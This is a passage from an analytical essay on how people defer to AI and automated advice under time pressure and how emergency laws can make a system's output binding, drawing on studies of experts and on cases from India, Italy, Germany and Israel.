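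Military cadets were somewhat harder to sway in a different task. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) had 62 US cadets work for three months in a command-and-control course with either a robot or a human adviser. Afterwards each cadet answered a dilemma about how many soldiers to sacrifice to save civilians. When the adviser recommended minimising total deaths, 20 of the 41 cadets with a robot changed their answer, as did 10 of the 21 with a human. The adviser then recommended protecting civilians instead, and 28 of these 30 cadets changed again. About half the cadets in each group therefore resisted the first recommendation. Changing one's answer isn't necessarily an error, because a moral dilemma has no agreed correct answer. But the similar results for robot and human advisers suggest that some apparent deference to machines is deference to any familiar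 adviser.

### Less time to check

The clearest test of time pressure on trained people is *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), in which 28 pathology experts, most with over 15 years of experience, estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later they estimated the same images again with help from an image-recognition model. In both rounds they had a ten-second countdown for half of the images. The model and its errors were real, and it was quite accurate on only about half of the images.

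Rosbach and colleagues measured reliance on a scale from 0, for an expert who ignored the software, to 1, for one who adopted its figure. Average reliance was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it, a statistically significant but modest increase. Part of the increase may not reflect greater reliance, because the measure counts any change from an expert's first estimate, even a change away from the software's figure, and hurried estimates probably vary more. A second analysis gave separate weights to the expert's first estimate and the software's advice. Under the countdown, the weight on the advice rose from 0.41 to 0.48, and the weight on the expert's own estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.50. This also suggests greater reliance, though noisier first estimates could have contributed to this result too.

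Greater reliance didn't lead to more commission errors, in which wrong advice moved an expert from the correct side of a clinically important threshold to the wrong one. The researchers found 19 such errors among 280 assessments, or about 7%, both with and without the countdown. The estimates in these cases were further from the truth under time pressure, by 28 percentage points on average instead of 19, but with so few cases the difference could easily be chance. The software also improved accuracy overall. Hurried experts using it missed the true figure by 12.2 points on average, while unhurried experts working alone missed by 13.6, so relying on it a little more when time was short was reasonable on the whole.

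Experience reduced reliance about as much as the countdown increased it. Reliance was 0.06 lower with each step up in experience, such as from the 5–10 year group to the 10–15 year group. Experts who were more confident in their unaided estimates also relied on the software slightly less, but those who were more confident while using it relied on it more. An expert's feeling of certainty therefore isn't a good sign that she has checked the advice. Rosbach and colleagues also observed that experts seemed reluctant to accept suggestions that contradicted their first assessment, whether or not the software was right. People can therefore rely on a machine selectively, accepting advice that confirms their judgment and discounting advice that contradicts it.

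Clinicians in simulated emergencies often decided before a recommendation could influence them. In Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues' *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), 35 surgeons, physicians and other clinicians had limited time to decide whether injured children needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. The researchers wrote the "AI" recommendations and made a quarter of them wrong. In about a third of the decisions that came with a recommendation, the clinician had answered and moved on before it appeared. In the 102 decisions with a wrong recommendation, clinicians chose or switched to the wrong answer after seeing it only eight times. Twelve of the 35 said they had ignored the recommendations, several because they thought them too crude or didn't know how the developers had trained the system.

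Even so, the odds of a correct decision were 1.8 times as high with recommendations and a summary of the patient's information as with no AI support. Some of that gain probably didn't come from the recommendations, because the answers clinicians gave before seeing them were also more accurate than in the other conditions. The experiment had no untimed version, so it can't show whether the deadline made these clinicians rely on the AI more or less.

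Whether people see a machine's advice before or after making their own decision may explain why results on time pressure conflict. Mastrianni and colleagues describe two earlier experiments with non-experts. Rastogi and colleagues showed people a machine's prediction at the start, and those with less time were less likely to adjust far enough away from it when it was wrong. Cao and colleagues had people decide first and then showed them the advice, and those with less time were less likely to accept it. In both experiments, people with less time stayed closer to what came first, which was the machine's prediction in one and their own decision in the other.

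Time pressure will probably make a mayor more likely to accept a recommendation to evacuate if her town's flood software opens with it, and more likely to keep her own view if she has to record that first. A third experiment that Mastrianni and colleagues describe, by Swaroop and colleagues, found that under time pressure people answered faster and about as accurately when the advice came first. An emergency service that wants speed therefore has a good reason to show the advice first, even though this encourages more deference. Making people decide first is slower and can also reduce acceptance of good advice along with bad.

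The effect of workload on reliance remains mostly untested. Earlier research that Rosbach and colleagues review links automation bias mainly to doing several tasks at once, though it also appears in single tasks when the machine's output is hard to verify. They note that pathologists usually feel rushed by the number of cases they have rather than by a countdown. A mayor with six threatened districts is under the same kind of pressure, and researchers can learn little about it by testing people with a ten-second timer on one image.

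### Advice from language models

Doctors using a language model can become more accurate and still give up many correct answers. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports that 46 physicians answered 70.8% of questions correctly alone and 82.6% with a model's help. Helpful changes to their answers outnumbered harmful ones by nearly five to one. But when a physician had been right and the model was wrong, the physician kept the right answer only 64.6% of the time.

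The physicians' failure rate of about 35% can't be compared directly with the pathologists' 7% because the two figures have different denominators. The pathologists' figure is a share of all their assessments, including those where the software was right. The physicians' figure covers only cases where they had the correct answer and then received wrong advice, so it is the better guide to how often wrong advice misleads people who already have the right answer.

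When the model's advice came with a supporting citation, physicians who had been wrong adopted correct advice 77% of the time, up from 34% without one, but physicians who had been right resisted wrong advice only 35% of the time, down from 92%. A citation seems to have made advice more persuasive without making physicians much better at telling good advice from bad. A language model advising the mayor could likewise attach a hydrological report to a mistaken forecast, and at midnight she would be unlikely to read the report.

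These figures compare aided with unaided answers and don't isolate the effect of a deadline. *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026) covers time limits directly, but it concerns critical thinking in general rather than emergency decisions. The best available evidence on officials, clinicians or soldiers who take a language model's advice in a hurry is therefore the physicians' results combined with those from older kinds of software. A deadline would plausibly make a persuasive citation more dangerous, because checking it takes time, but this is still a guess.

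### From volunteers to trained officials

None of these experiments put a trained official in a real emergency, and the two most alarming results come from students and online participants who had no training for the task. The trained groups were more independent. An experienced duty officer will probably give a machine's advice substantial weight, somewhat more if she sees it first and has little time, but still reject some of it. These experiments don't justify predicting that all trained staff would follow a faulty system in an emergency.

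Experience may protect officials least in extreme emergencies, when they need it most. A pathologist with 15 years of practice has seen thousands of slides like the next one, but a mayor who has handled several ordinary floods may never have faced one that topped the levee. In such a flood, she is closer to the position of Holbrook and colleagues' participants, who were unsure of their own judgement and had no way of knowing whether the machine's was better.

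People also need chances to learn from a machine's mistakes, and emergencies rarely provide them. In the virtual mazes, one bad trip put off nearly half of the people in the emergency version. But a flood system might be right on two hundred quiet nights and fail on the first dangerous one, when all the mayor has learned is that it is reliable.

Officials in a real emergency may also have to answer to an inquiry afterwards, which no volunteer did. Some clinicians in Mastrianni and colleagues' study worried that ignoring the system in practice could have legal consequences or make colleagues distrust them, and one surgical resident thought they might be more afraid to contradict it in real time. An official who fears blame might check the advice more carefully, or might follow it because a recorded recommendation is a good defence. Experiments can't show which is more common if their participants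 face no consequences.

The experiments also mostly measured how people respond to advice they can see. An official who relies on a warning system may be more likely to err by omission, failing to check the river because no alert has arrived. Emergency services could study both kinds of error in their own training exercises by planting a false alert in some and suppressing a true one in others. They could also vary the deadline and the number of districts under threat, and include a calm version for comparison. These exercises would test the people who will be on duty in the next flood without putting anyone in danger.

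## Emergency laws that leave powers undefined

An official who hurriedly defers to an AI system can change her mind later, but the people under her orders can face legal punishment if they disobey. Under many emergency statutes, this can include people who ignore a computer's output, even if the legislators who passed the statute did not know about the system.

### From a broad clause to a legal duty

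Suppose the invented town is in a state whose 1950s disaster statute lets the governor declare an emergency when a disaster threatens and take "necessary measures" while it lasts. Disobeying an emergency order is an offence. At ten at night the governor declares an emergency because the river is rising. At eleven his emergency director orders everyone to leave any area that the state's flood system shows in red. A resident whose street turns red at two in the morning is then legally required to leave, and the police can fine her if she stays.

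The legislature never debated the flood system, its error rate or who may correct it. One official linked the system to the emergency powers in a single sentence on the night of the emergency, so residents had no chance to argue about it in advance. When the town council passed its own ordinance, they could at least debate the forecast and the five-metre threshold beforehand.

The order's wording matters because it can cover either the area marked red on the map at eleven o'clock, which a person has looked at and adopted, or whatever area turns red later. In the second case, the system keeps changing people's duties without anyone signing anything further.

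Broad clauses of this kind are common in the United States. Kevin Frazier, writing for the Cato Institute in October 2026, notes that many state statutes were designed for floods, fires and enemy attacks but define a disaster broadly enough to include almost any man-made threat to life or property. Schwab's *Gubernatorial Emergency Powers* reports that 42 governors have had the power to suspend statutes or regulations in a disaster, and that 35 of them could suspend statutes. A governor can use this power to let hospitals take on nurses from other states without waiting for licences, and might also use it to suspend a rule that requires agencies to test software before they rely on it.

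Financial regulators have shown how far officials can stretch such language. The Federal Reserve may lend in "unusual and exigent" circumstances, which the statute doesn't define. *Clarity Before Crisis* (Menon, 2026) describes how the Fed used this power in 2008 for an $85 billion rescue of the insurer AIG and took 79.9% of the company in return. One federal court deferred to the Fed, while another found that it had no authority to take the shares. No AI was involved, but the case is a fair guide to how officials read a vague clause in a crisis. They take it to cover whatever they think the crisis requires, and courts rule on whether it does only years later.

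### India's Aarogya Setu app

A 2020 case in India closely resembled the invented town's order. In early April, the government launched a contact-tracing app, Aarogya Setu, as a voluntary tool. NDTV reported about 94 million downloads by May. The app used Bluetooth and GPS to alert people who might have been near someone who later tested positive for the coronavirus, and it helped users assess their own risk. These functions need little more than matching records and applying rules, so the case is better evidence about the law than about AI.

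On 24 March the National Disaster Management Authority, which the prime minister chairs, recorded that it was satisfied the epidemic threatened the country. The Disaster Management Act of 2005 allowed the authority to take whatever measures it considered necessary. It directed the National Executive Committee to issue guidelines, and the Home Secretary, who chairs the committee, issued them the same day. Under the Act, anyone who refused to comply with a direction "without reasonable cause" risked up to a year in prison, or up to two years if the refusal led to deaths or put lives in imminent danger.

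The Ministry of Home Affairs' *List of COVID-19 related Advisories, Guidelines, Letters, SoPs and Orders of MHA* reproduces an order of 15 April under which the use of the app "will be encouraged" for all employees. The line was among directives that district magistrates were to enforce with fines and prosecutions. An encouragement is hard to violate, so the penalties had little effect on this directive, but the government needed to change only a few words to make the app compulsory.

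On 1 May a new order made the app mandatory for all public and private employees and, as NDTV reported, made the head of each organisation responsible for "100 percent coverage". Local authorities had to ensure the same coverage among residents of containment zones, the areas under the strictest lockdown. Managers and officials both had reason to comply. Under the Act, the person in charge of a company that commits an offence is presumed guilty unless he can prove that he didn't know or that he took due care. The Act also punishes an officer who refuses to perform a duty under it, unless he has a superior's written permission or another lawful excuse.

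This order required people to use the app but didn't tell them to obey its ratings. In late April, the personnel ministry had already ordered central government employees to check the app before leaving home and to travel to work only if it showed "safe" or "low risk", according to Scroll.in's *Covid-19*. A senior officer in each department had to ensure strict compliance, The Quint reported.

The order with criminal penalties covered millions of workers but required them only to install and use the app. The order that made the app's rating binding was an employer's instruction to its staff, a much smaller group. A single order combining the two would have been simple to write. A worker prosecuted under it could have argued that she had reasonable cause to ignore a mistaken rating, but she would have struggled to prove the mistake because she couldn't inspect the contact records behind it.

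### How the app's authority ended

Employers objected first. Inc42's *New Aarogya Setu Rules For Companies Eases Burden On Founders, Employers* describes IT companies demanding that the government retract the rule. Jackson Mathew, who employed more than 50 people making paper cups, petitioned the Kerala High Court. His lawyer argued that Mathew could face prosecution if his workers didn't download the app, Bar and Bench reported.

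On 17 May the Ministry of Home Affairs (2020) relaxed the requirement. Employers now had to ensure "on best effort basis" that staff with compatible phones installed the app, and district authorities could only advise other people to install it. In the order, the ministry gave no reason for the change, so it's unclear whether companies, petitioners or privacy campaigners had the most influence. The general penalty clause stayed in place, so employers had to guess whether a poor effort was an offence.

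Other offices were slow to follow the retreat. On 19 May an order from the Indian Council of Medical Research, ICMR (2020), still described the app as mandatory for staff. On 4 June the health ministry issued a procedure for offices, and the Karnataka High Court (2021) later said that one of its clauses sought to make installation and use of the app mandatory for employees. The airport authority confirmed to the Kerala court only in August that the app was optional for passengers on domestic flights, according to LiveLaw's *Downloading Of Aarogya Setu App Not Mandatory For Domestic Flight Passengers* (2020). Each office had copied the rule into its own instructions, which remained in place after the original was withdrawn.

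In Karnataka, the petitioner Anivar Aravind argued that the app was unconstitutional because no law authorised its invasion of privacy, according to SFLC.in's *Submissions of the Petitioner*. The government relied on its disaster management plan and executive powers, and claimed that the app served the public interest, LawStreet reported. In October 2020 the court ordered that, without a law, government agencies could not deny people any benefit for not installing the app, according to MediaNama. In January 2021 it provisionally held that the government's rules for sharing users' health data were unlawful, and stopped agencies from sharing the data without informed consent, according to SFLC.in's *Anivar A Aravind v. Union of India*.

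These were interim rulings, and the first came more than five months after the May order. By then the ministry that wrote the national requirement had long since softened it. The court's order still protected people against the remaining rules, but it came too late to help a worker who had to choose between installing the app and losing her wages in the first week of May.

In March 2022 the ministry wrote that it would stop issuing Covid containment orders under the Act, two years after the first lockdown order, which was meant to last 21 days. In 2023 the government told parliament that it had discontinued the app's contact-tracing feature and deleted the data. The compulsory stage had ended quickly because the order burdened companies that could complain effectively, and because people had to carry it out. The government can still use the same law to require another app.

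### Relaxing the rules on AI itself

Emergencies can also weaken the rules that normally restrict AI. Even without a broad clause, a government can then use a system that those rules would have prohibited, or use one before anyone has checked it.

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans police from using live facial recognition and similar tools in public places, except for a few purposes such as finding a missing person or preventing an imminent attack. For these, the police need advance approval from a judge or an independent authority. If urgency justifies it, they can start without approval but must request it within 24 hours. If the request is rejected, they must stop immediately and delete the data and results. Even in urgent cases, the article forbids any decision with an adverse legal effect on a person based solely on the system's output, so an officer who receives a match needs some other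 ground for an arrest.

The Act will normally require an assessment of high-risk systems, such as those that dispatch ambulances, before anyone uses them. Under Article 46, a national regulator can allow a system into service before the assessment is finished for exceptional reasons, such as protecting life or public security, but only if it concludes that the system meets the Act's substantive requirements, including human oversight. When there is an imminent threat to life, police and civil protection authorities can start using a system without permission, as long as they request it during or after use. If the regulator refuses, they have to stop using the system and discard its outputs.

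Deleting a facial match may undo much of the harm, but discarding a dispatch system's output won't undo the harm of sending an ambulance to the wrong district. The urgency exception therefore removes more protection when a system directs action than when it collects information. It still requires a named authority outside the rescue service to review the case soon afterwards, which is a substantial safeguard if the emergency lasts for weeks.

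The American memorandum M-25-21 is looser. An agency's own chief AI officer can waive any of the required precautions for a high-impact system after finding in writing that following them would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The waiver does not require an emergency, though an agency would find it easiest to demonstrate such an impediment during one. The Pentagon has a separate waiver for urgent military need.

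Such exceptions and a broad emergency clause can be more dangerous together than either is alone. In the invented town, the director's order would make the flood map binding, and a waiver would remove the test that might have revealed a faulty gauge.

### Can an official hand the decision to software?

Lawyers have long objected to arrangements like the director's order. When a legislature gives a power to a named official, it chooses who must exercise judgement, and that official generally can't delegate that judgement unless the statute permits it.

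Under a related rule, American courts require legislatures to provide an "intelligible principle" to guide anyone to whom they give power. The Michigan Supreme Court used this rule in 2020 to strike down a 1945 law that let governors exercise emergency powers indefinitely. As Schwab recounts, the judges split four to three along party lines, and the supreme courts of Kentucky and Pennsylvania rejected similar challenges. Governors would have found it hard to predict how their own state's court would rule.

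Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, argues that people could borrow from this body of law when they delegate decisions to AI. They would give the system clear guidance and a limited purpose, require it to give reasons for its decisions, and reserve some matters for humans. His analysis, which he calls preliminary, mainly concerns AI systems that help govern other AI systems. But legislatures adopted these rules because they had to rely on agencies that knew more than they did, and the mayor is in the same position with her flood software.

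The objection fails when a mayor signs an evacuation order composed by software after reading the draft and having the chance to change it, since officials have always signed documents that their clerks wrote. If she signed after only ten seconds, the objection is sound in principle but hard to prove. A court would see a valid power, the right official and a signature, and a resident would need evidence of what happened in those ten seconds.

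An Australian court did consider how a document had been produced in *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018). A tax officer had entered details into a computer template, which generated a letter that appeared to release a taxpayer from some interest charges. Two of the three judges held that the letter wasn't a decision, because nobody had gone through the mental process of reaching one. The taxpayer therefore lost, since he couldn't hold the tax office to a decision it had never made. The same reasoning might let a resident escape a fine under an order that no official had considered, but it could also let a town disown an automatic all-clear after people had relied on it and gone home.

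The objection is strongest against an order that covers whatever area the map currently shows in red. At two in the morning, no official decided that a particular street had to empty. The mayor could reply that she had chosen a rule and the software only applied it, just as an order to leave any flooded street applies to whichever streets flood. This is a good answer if the map turns red when a gauge reads five metres, but a poor one if a model weighs traffic, hospital capacity and likely deaths before colouring the map, because the statute gave the job of weighing those factors to the mayor.

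Requiring reasons may not solve the problem. Caputo explains that American courts often can't judge whether an expert agency was right, so they check that it considered the evidence and gave its true reasons, not a justification invented afterwards. A language model can write plausible reasons for an order in seconds, even if the mayor issued the order only because the system recommended it. A court that read only those written reasons wouldn't find out.

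### Who declares the emergency

John Ferejohn and Pasquale Pasquino's *The Law of the Exception* (2004) draws a different safeguard from the Roman republic, which is that whoever declares an emergency shouldn't exercise the powers it creates. When the Senate believed that Rome was in danger, it asked the consuls to name a dictator, who held exceptional powers for at most six months. The dictator didn't decide that there was an emergency, and a consul couldn't appoint himself.

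The usual reason for separating the power to declare an emergency from the power to direct the response is that someone who gains power from an emergency has a motive to find one. A flood-forecasting program has no such motive, but the separation also guards against honest mistakes. If the program both detects the flood and directs the evacuation, a faulty gauge that makes it report a flood will also make an evacuation look like the right response, and the decision to evacuate will appear to confirm the report. Someone who has to declare the emergency on other evidence, such as a duty engineer's reading from the bridge, has a chance to catch the error.

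A second program would provide this check only if it didn't share the first one's weaknesses. Two models that use the same gauge, or that the same company trained on the same records, could easily fail together. The decision to end the emergency also needs this check, because when a system's readings keep the declaration in force, the same mistake repeated every night can prolong the system's authority.

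Requiring someone outside the control room to declare the emergency takes time, and a town hit by a flash flood may have only minutes. To reduce the harm from this delay, the law could let the system warn everyone immediately but allow penalties, locked barriers and forced removal only after the declaration. Most people would probably leave after a credible warning anyway.

American governors usually declare the emergency and then exercise the powers themselves. India satisfied the principle on paper in 2020, since one body found that there was a disaster and another issued the orders, but both belonged to the central government and acted on the same day. For the separation to be real, the declaring body also needs its own information and some freedom to refuse.

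### Limiting the powers in advance

Frazier wants legislatures to settle these matters before an AI emergency. A governor would need objective, verifiable findings to declare one, perhaps from a technical body independent of the company whose system caused it. The declaration would lapse within a short period, such as 14 days, unless the legislature approved it, and each renewal would require a new vote and new evidence. The law would list the powers available for AI incidents and leave out the most sweeping, such as commandeering property. Frazier proposes these limits for emergencies that AI causes. They could also apply when AI is used to respond to an emergency, as in the flood order, provided that the list covered orders based on a system's output.

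Menon makes a similar case for financial law. He would rather have the statute set the triggers, scope and duration of emergency powers than rely on judges to control them, because judges work slowly and with limited information, while a bank can collapse within hours. India's experience supports his point that courts are slow.

Clear triggers can limit power, but they can also transfer it. If a statute allows emergency powers when a forecast passes a certain probability, whoever builds and maintains the forecasting model has considerable influence over when those powers begin. Frazier's independent technical body would partly solve this problem if its members examined the evidence themselves, but not if they forwarded the output of a model that only its developer understands.

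Others think that legislatures have already gone too far. Schwab, a former general counsel of Pennsylvania, counts fifteen states whose legislatures reduced their governors' emergency powers after the pandemic began, plus Michigan, where the court reduced them. Together, these states have about 43% of the US population. He distinguishes principled constraints, which hold a governor to account while leaving her able to act, from structural disablements, which take away that ability. In his example, a Montana wildfire is only 40% contained when the governor's emergency powers expire after 21 days, and the part-time legislature can't assemble enough members to extend them. Frazier's 14-day limit would be even shorter.

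The wildfire is hypothetical, and Schwab acknowledges that researchers have yet to test whether the new limits make responses worse. His worry is still reasonable, because the public can be harmed if every emergency power expires at once while the legislature is absent. He would instead have lawmakers called into session automatically, require governors to report more, and let legislatures modify particular orders without ending the whole emergency.

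Letting lawmakers remove part of an order suits orders that depend on software. They could have removed the app requirement from India's lockdown rules and kept the rules on hospitals, much as the ministry eventually did. A short deadline would also be less disruptive if it applied only to the provision that makes a system's output binding. If a vote to renew that provision failed, the governor would lose the automatic map but could still order an evacuation street by street. Expiry dates alone may not be enough, since legislatures have often renewed emergency powers with little scrutiny.

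*Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* (O'Keefe 2026, Institute for Law and AI) proposes controls on the AI systems themselves. Congress would name "Protected Use Cases", such as criminal investigations, prosecutions and domestic military deployments, and ban AI from them by default. To lift the ban for a particular system, the president would submit a detailed proposal covering the model, its safeguards, its permitted users and its test results, and Congress would have to approve it by ordinary law. Officials who deliberately broke the ban could face criminal penalties.

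O'Keefe's case rests on the people AI might replace. Soldiers and civil servants have their own values and can go to prison for breaking the law, so a president who wants to abuse his power has to find many people willing to help. Software could be built to obey without hesitation. Rozenshtein (2025), in *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, makes the broader claim that earlier expansions of presidential power still faced human limitations, which AI eliminates. "Eliminates" is too strong for today's systems, which still need people to install, supply and repair them. But India's app requirement shows how useful those limitations can be. The government had to ask thousands of employers to enforce it, and they protested. If the app had been able to lock the office door, the government wouldn't have needed the employers' cooperation.

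O'Keefe's plan depends on Congress, which is often too divided to pass much simpler laws. He acknowledges this and proposes a new congressional office with its own technical experts, but admits that it probably wouldn't be enough to revive Congress. The plan also has no exception for emergencies. A president facing an attack would have to do without unapproved systems unless Congress wrote an exception, and Congress would then face the old problem of defining an emergency.

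Aarogya Setu would probably have escaped these proposals. O'Keefe would approve narrow AI systems in advance, and a contact-tracing app is narrower than most. Frazier's list of permitted tools would have covered the app only if legislators had thought of it. A general clause in emergency statutes might work better. It could bar any order from making a person's duties depend on a system's output unless the order names the system and the official who can lift the duty. That part of the order would lapse after two weeks unless the legislature approved it. An official could still avoid the clause by copying the system's recommendation into an order and signing it as her own.

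## Orders triggered or enforced automatically by a system's output

A government can also impose restrictions without an official signing each order. It can write a standing order under which a restriction takes effect when an indicator, such as an infection rate, reaches a preset value, called a trigger. Or it can have a system order particular individuals to stay at home, or refuse them entry. People still decide on the trigger, but they do so in advance and for every region at once. When a system issues orders to individuals, often no official considers a person's case until that person complains.

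During the pandemic, several governments used a system's output to trigger or enforce orders automatically. These systems mostly counted cases, matched phone locations and compared numbers with thresholds. Such tasks need little or no machine learning, so the systems are limited as evidence about today's AI in the same way as the Dutch grant and traffic-fine computers.

### Italy's coloured zones

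In spring 2020 the Italian government chose 21 indicators to monitor the epidemic in each region. They measured how complete the region's data were, how well the region tested people and traced their contacts, how fast the virus was spreading and how full the hospitals were. A prime minister's decree of 3 November 2020 used these indicators to sort the regions into yellow, orange and red zones. In a red zone, bars, restaurants and most shops closed, and people needed a reason such as work or health to leave their municipality, according to FIRSTonline's *New Dpcm, there is the text*.

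Each week the National Institute of Health, the health ministry and representatives of the regions first checked whether each region's data were complete enough to use. A region that failed immediately counted as high-risk. They then answered short lists of questions about whether the virus was spreading faster and whether hospitals could cope. The answers gave a probability of further spread and an expected impact, which a grid combined into a risk level from very low to very high. Separately, they used Rt, the average number of people each infected person infects, to place the region in one of four scenarios. Under the November rules, a region at high or very high risk turned red in the worst scenario and orange in the second worst. Any region in the two milder scenarios stayed yellow, whatever its risk level.

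It was unclear how much officials still decided. Prime Minister Giuseppe Conte first described the zone changes as automatic. The Local (2020) reported that after he met the governors, the final text provided for restrictions "in agreement with the president of the region". FIRSTonline described the changes as automatic but added that each required a decree from the health ministry. In practice, Health Minister Roberto Speranza signed ordinances that placed the regions in their zones.

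Legally, a region's restrictions didn't change until Speranza signed. But Conte had publicly defended the criteria as "predefined and objective" and not open to negotiation, according to Corriere del Ticino's *Italy* (2020). A minister who kept a region yellow against the formula would have seemed to be doing its governor a favour. The governors seem to have understood this, since they complained in a joint statement that the technical bodies assessing the risk would take too many of the decisions, and asked for their own health authorities to be able to challenge a calculation before it took effect.

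The formula also used old data. The first zones began on 6 November but relied on figures from 19–25 October. A region that turned red had to stay red for at least 15 days. Calabria and Valle d'Aosta turned red with some of the lowest case numbers in the country, and outsiders could hardly check why, because the published documents didn't link each indicator to the question it helped to answer. On 6 December, Abruzzo ignored its assigned colour and declared itself orange, though the government didn't allow the change until the 12th.

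### Lombardy's week in the red zone

On 15 January 2021 the institute put Lombardy's Rt at 1.4. According to Affaritaliani's *Cronostoria riscontro errore in algoritmo ISS* (2021), a chronology that gives the region's side, Speranza telephoned the governor, Attilio Fontana, to warn him that Lombardy would turn red. Fontana objected that the region's indicators were all good. Speranza signed the order anyway. The restrictions began on 17 January (Italian Ministry of Health, *Minister Speranza signs new ordinances*, 2021) and closed most shops in the country's wealthiest region.

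Fontana's objection was only partly right. For the week of 4–10 January, the Italian Ministry of Health (2021) had rated the probability of further spread in Lombardy as moderate and the impact of the disease as high. One measure of the trend in cases was rising and another was falling. With such mixed evidence, much depended on Rt.

Two days into the closures, Lombardy appealed to the regional administrative court, ANSA's *COVID* (2021) reported. The court didn't settle the matter because Rt changed first. Bassani's *“Rt sbagliato”, la Lombardia può uscire dalla zona rossa* (2021) gave an Rt of 0.8 for 22 January. New ordinances moved Lombardy to orange from 24 January, after seven days in red.

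The Italian National Institute of Health explained the error in a press release, *Lombardy* (2021). It calculated Rt from patients with symptoms. Lombardy had sent in an unusually large number of records that gave the date symptoms began but left their severity blank. The institute's method counted these patients as having symptoms at first, then removed them from the count if the severity field was still blank when they recovered.

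Suppose 1,000 people fall ill every week, and each week's count also starts with 500 incomplete records that don't belong in it. In the older weeks, the patients in those records have recovered and dropped out of the count, leaving 1,000. The newest week still shows 1,500, so the epidemic appears to have grown by half even though it is steady.

Lombardy blamed the institute, which blamed Lombardy's data. The institute said that it used the same algorithm for every region, that it had raised the anomaly with Lombardy several times, and that it sent each region its figure in advance and took silence as assent. Even if all of this was true, the procedure could still have been a bad one. The institute's staff knew that Lombardy's records were odd, but shops still had to close because of the figure. The rule about silence worked like the invented town's thirty-minute default, because a region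 that overlooked an error had formally approved it.

Lombardy was also unusually well placed to contest its classification. Unlike a single shopkeeper, it held the underlying records, employed people who could redo the calculation and had a governor whom the newspapers quoted daily. ANSA (2021) reported that the governors from the League, a right-wing party, asked for an immediate revision of the classification system. But the government kept coloured zones until the state of emergency ended on 31 March 2022.

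### How often a trigger misfires

Even with perfect records, an estimate such as Rt varies by chance. Suppose a region's true value is 1.15, the trigger is 1.25, and the estimate has a standard error (the typical size of its random error) of 0.1. The government wrongly restricts the region whenever the estimate is at least one standard error too high, which happens about 16% of the time if the errors follow a bell curve. With twenty such regions and independent errors, it wrongly restricts an average of about three a week, and only about one week in thirty passes without a mistake.

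A minimum period under restrictions makes this worse. If each region restricted by mistake has to wait two weeks for its next assessment, five or six of the twenty regions will be wrongly restricted at any given time.

The obvious remedies have a drawback for regions where the danger is real. The table compares twenty regions that should stay open, each with a true value of 1.15, with twenty that should close, each with a true value of 1.35.

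| Rule | Wrongly restricted, of 20 at 1.15 | Wrongly left open, of 20 at 1.35 |
|---|---|---|
| One estimate above 1.25 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Two weekly estimates in a row above 1.25 | 0.5 | 5.8 |
| One estimate above 1.40 | 0.1 | 13.8 |
| One estimate above 1.25, standard error halved to 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Only a more precise estimate can reduce both needless closures and missed outbreaks, and halving a standard error usually takes about four times as much data. Without that precision, somebody has to decide how many needless closures to accept to avoid one missed outbreak. A minister who decides case by case can make that tradeoff differently for a ski resort in February than for a city with full hospitals. Whoever sets an automatic trigger makes the same tradeoff for every place, and may not realize they are making it.

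The calculation covers only random error, but Lombardy's error was systematic. The same incomplete records inflated several weeks' estimates, so waiting for a second high reading might not have helped. Catching such an error requires evidence that doesn't pass through the same database, such as a count of occupied hospital beds.

### Germany's emergency brake

In April 2021, Germany went further than Italy by not requiring a signature. Under the "federal emergency brake", restrictions applied in any city or district that recorded more than 100 new infections per 100,000 inhabitants within seven days, on three consecutive days. They took effect two days later, according to the Federal Constitutional Court's summary of the rule, and a similar rule lifted them when the rate fell. The restrictions included a curfew from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. and limited private gatherings to one household plus one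 other person. Parliament had written the measures into the statute, so no minister or local official had to order them.

The German trigger was much easier to check than the Italian one. Anyone with the case count and the population could do the division, and a restaurant owner could see a closure coming several days ahead. But a single indicator omits a lot of relevant information. A district that tests more people finds more infections, and in a district of 50,000 people the threshold is 50 cases in a week, which could all come from an outbreak in one factory. The three-day condition was also weaker than it looks, because three consecutive seven-day totals span only nine days and have five days in common. A backlog of old cases reported on one of those five days would raise all three totals.

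Critics objected that the law applied automatically. Normally a resident who thinks a curfew is excessive can challenge the authority that imposed it, and a court can ask that authority for its reasons. Here parliament alone had imposed the curfew. In November 2021 the German Federal Constitutional Court (2021) considered, among other things, whether parliament could choose this form of law and whether linking the measures to the infection rate was suitable. It upheld the curfew and the contact limits as proportionate, according to Mondaq's *Situation of extreme danger*. The brake had already expired under the statute on 30 June, almost five months earlier.

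That end date may be the best feature of the German law, because Parliament tied the decision to a number for less than three months and would have had to vote again to continue.

### Quarantine by text message in Israel

Triggers restrict everyone in an area, so many people are affected and can complain together. Israel instead used a system that singled out individuals. According to *Who Will Watch the Watchmen* (Cahane, 2020), the country's domestic security service, Shin Bet, had spent almost two decades secretly building a counterterrorism database of who contacted whom by phone and from where. In March 2020 the government had the agency use this data to find people who had been near a coronavirus patient.

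Israel's health ministry sent the security service a patient's details. The State Comptroller of Israel's *Use of Security Service's Tech Capability to Assist with Epidemiological Studies* describes how the service traced the patient's movements over the previous 10 to 14 days and looked for people who had spent at least 15 minutes within two metres of the patient. The ministry then texted those people to tell them to isolate. Anyone who broke isolation risked a heavy fine or jail. By 3 August 2020 the service had identified 499,577 contacts of 43,250 patients.

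The duty to isolate came from separate health orders, not from the statute that authorised the tracking. The orders covered anyone who had been in close contact with a patient, and in practice the text message determined who counted as a close contact. Recipients could appeal, but they had to stay isolated until the ministry answered. If the ministry rejected an appeal, it had to do so within 24 hours and give reasons, according to the Supreme Court of Israel's *בג"ץ 6732/20* (2021).

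Only government staff had to obey the ratings from India's Aarogya Setu app. Israel's system reached anyone with a phone, without requiring them to install anything.

Many of the messages were wrong. A ministry official told parliament that 70,949 people received one in the first week after the tracking resumed in July 2020, according to The Jerusalem Post's *12,000 Israelis mistakenly quarantined by Shin Bet’s tracking system*. About a third appealed, and the ministry released 54% of those, or more than 12,000 people, about 18% of everyone who received a message. Shwartz Altshuler and Aridor Hershkovitz (2020) similarly put the false positive rate at 17–24%, depending on the week.

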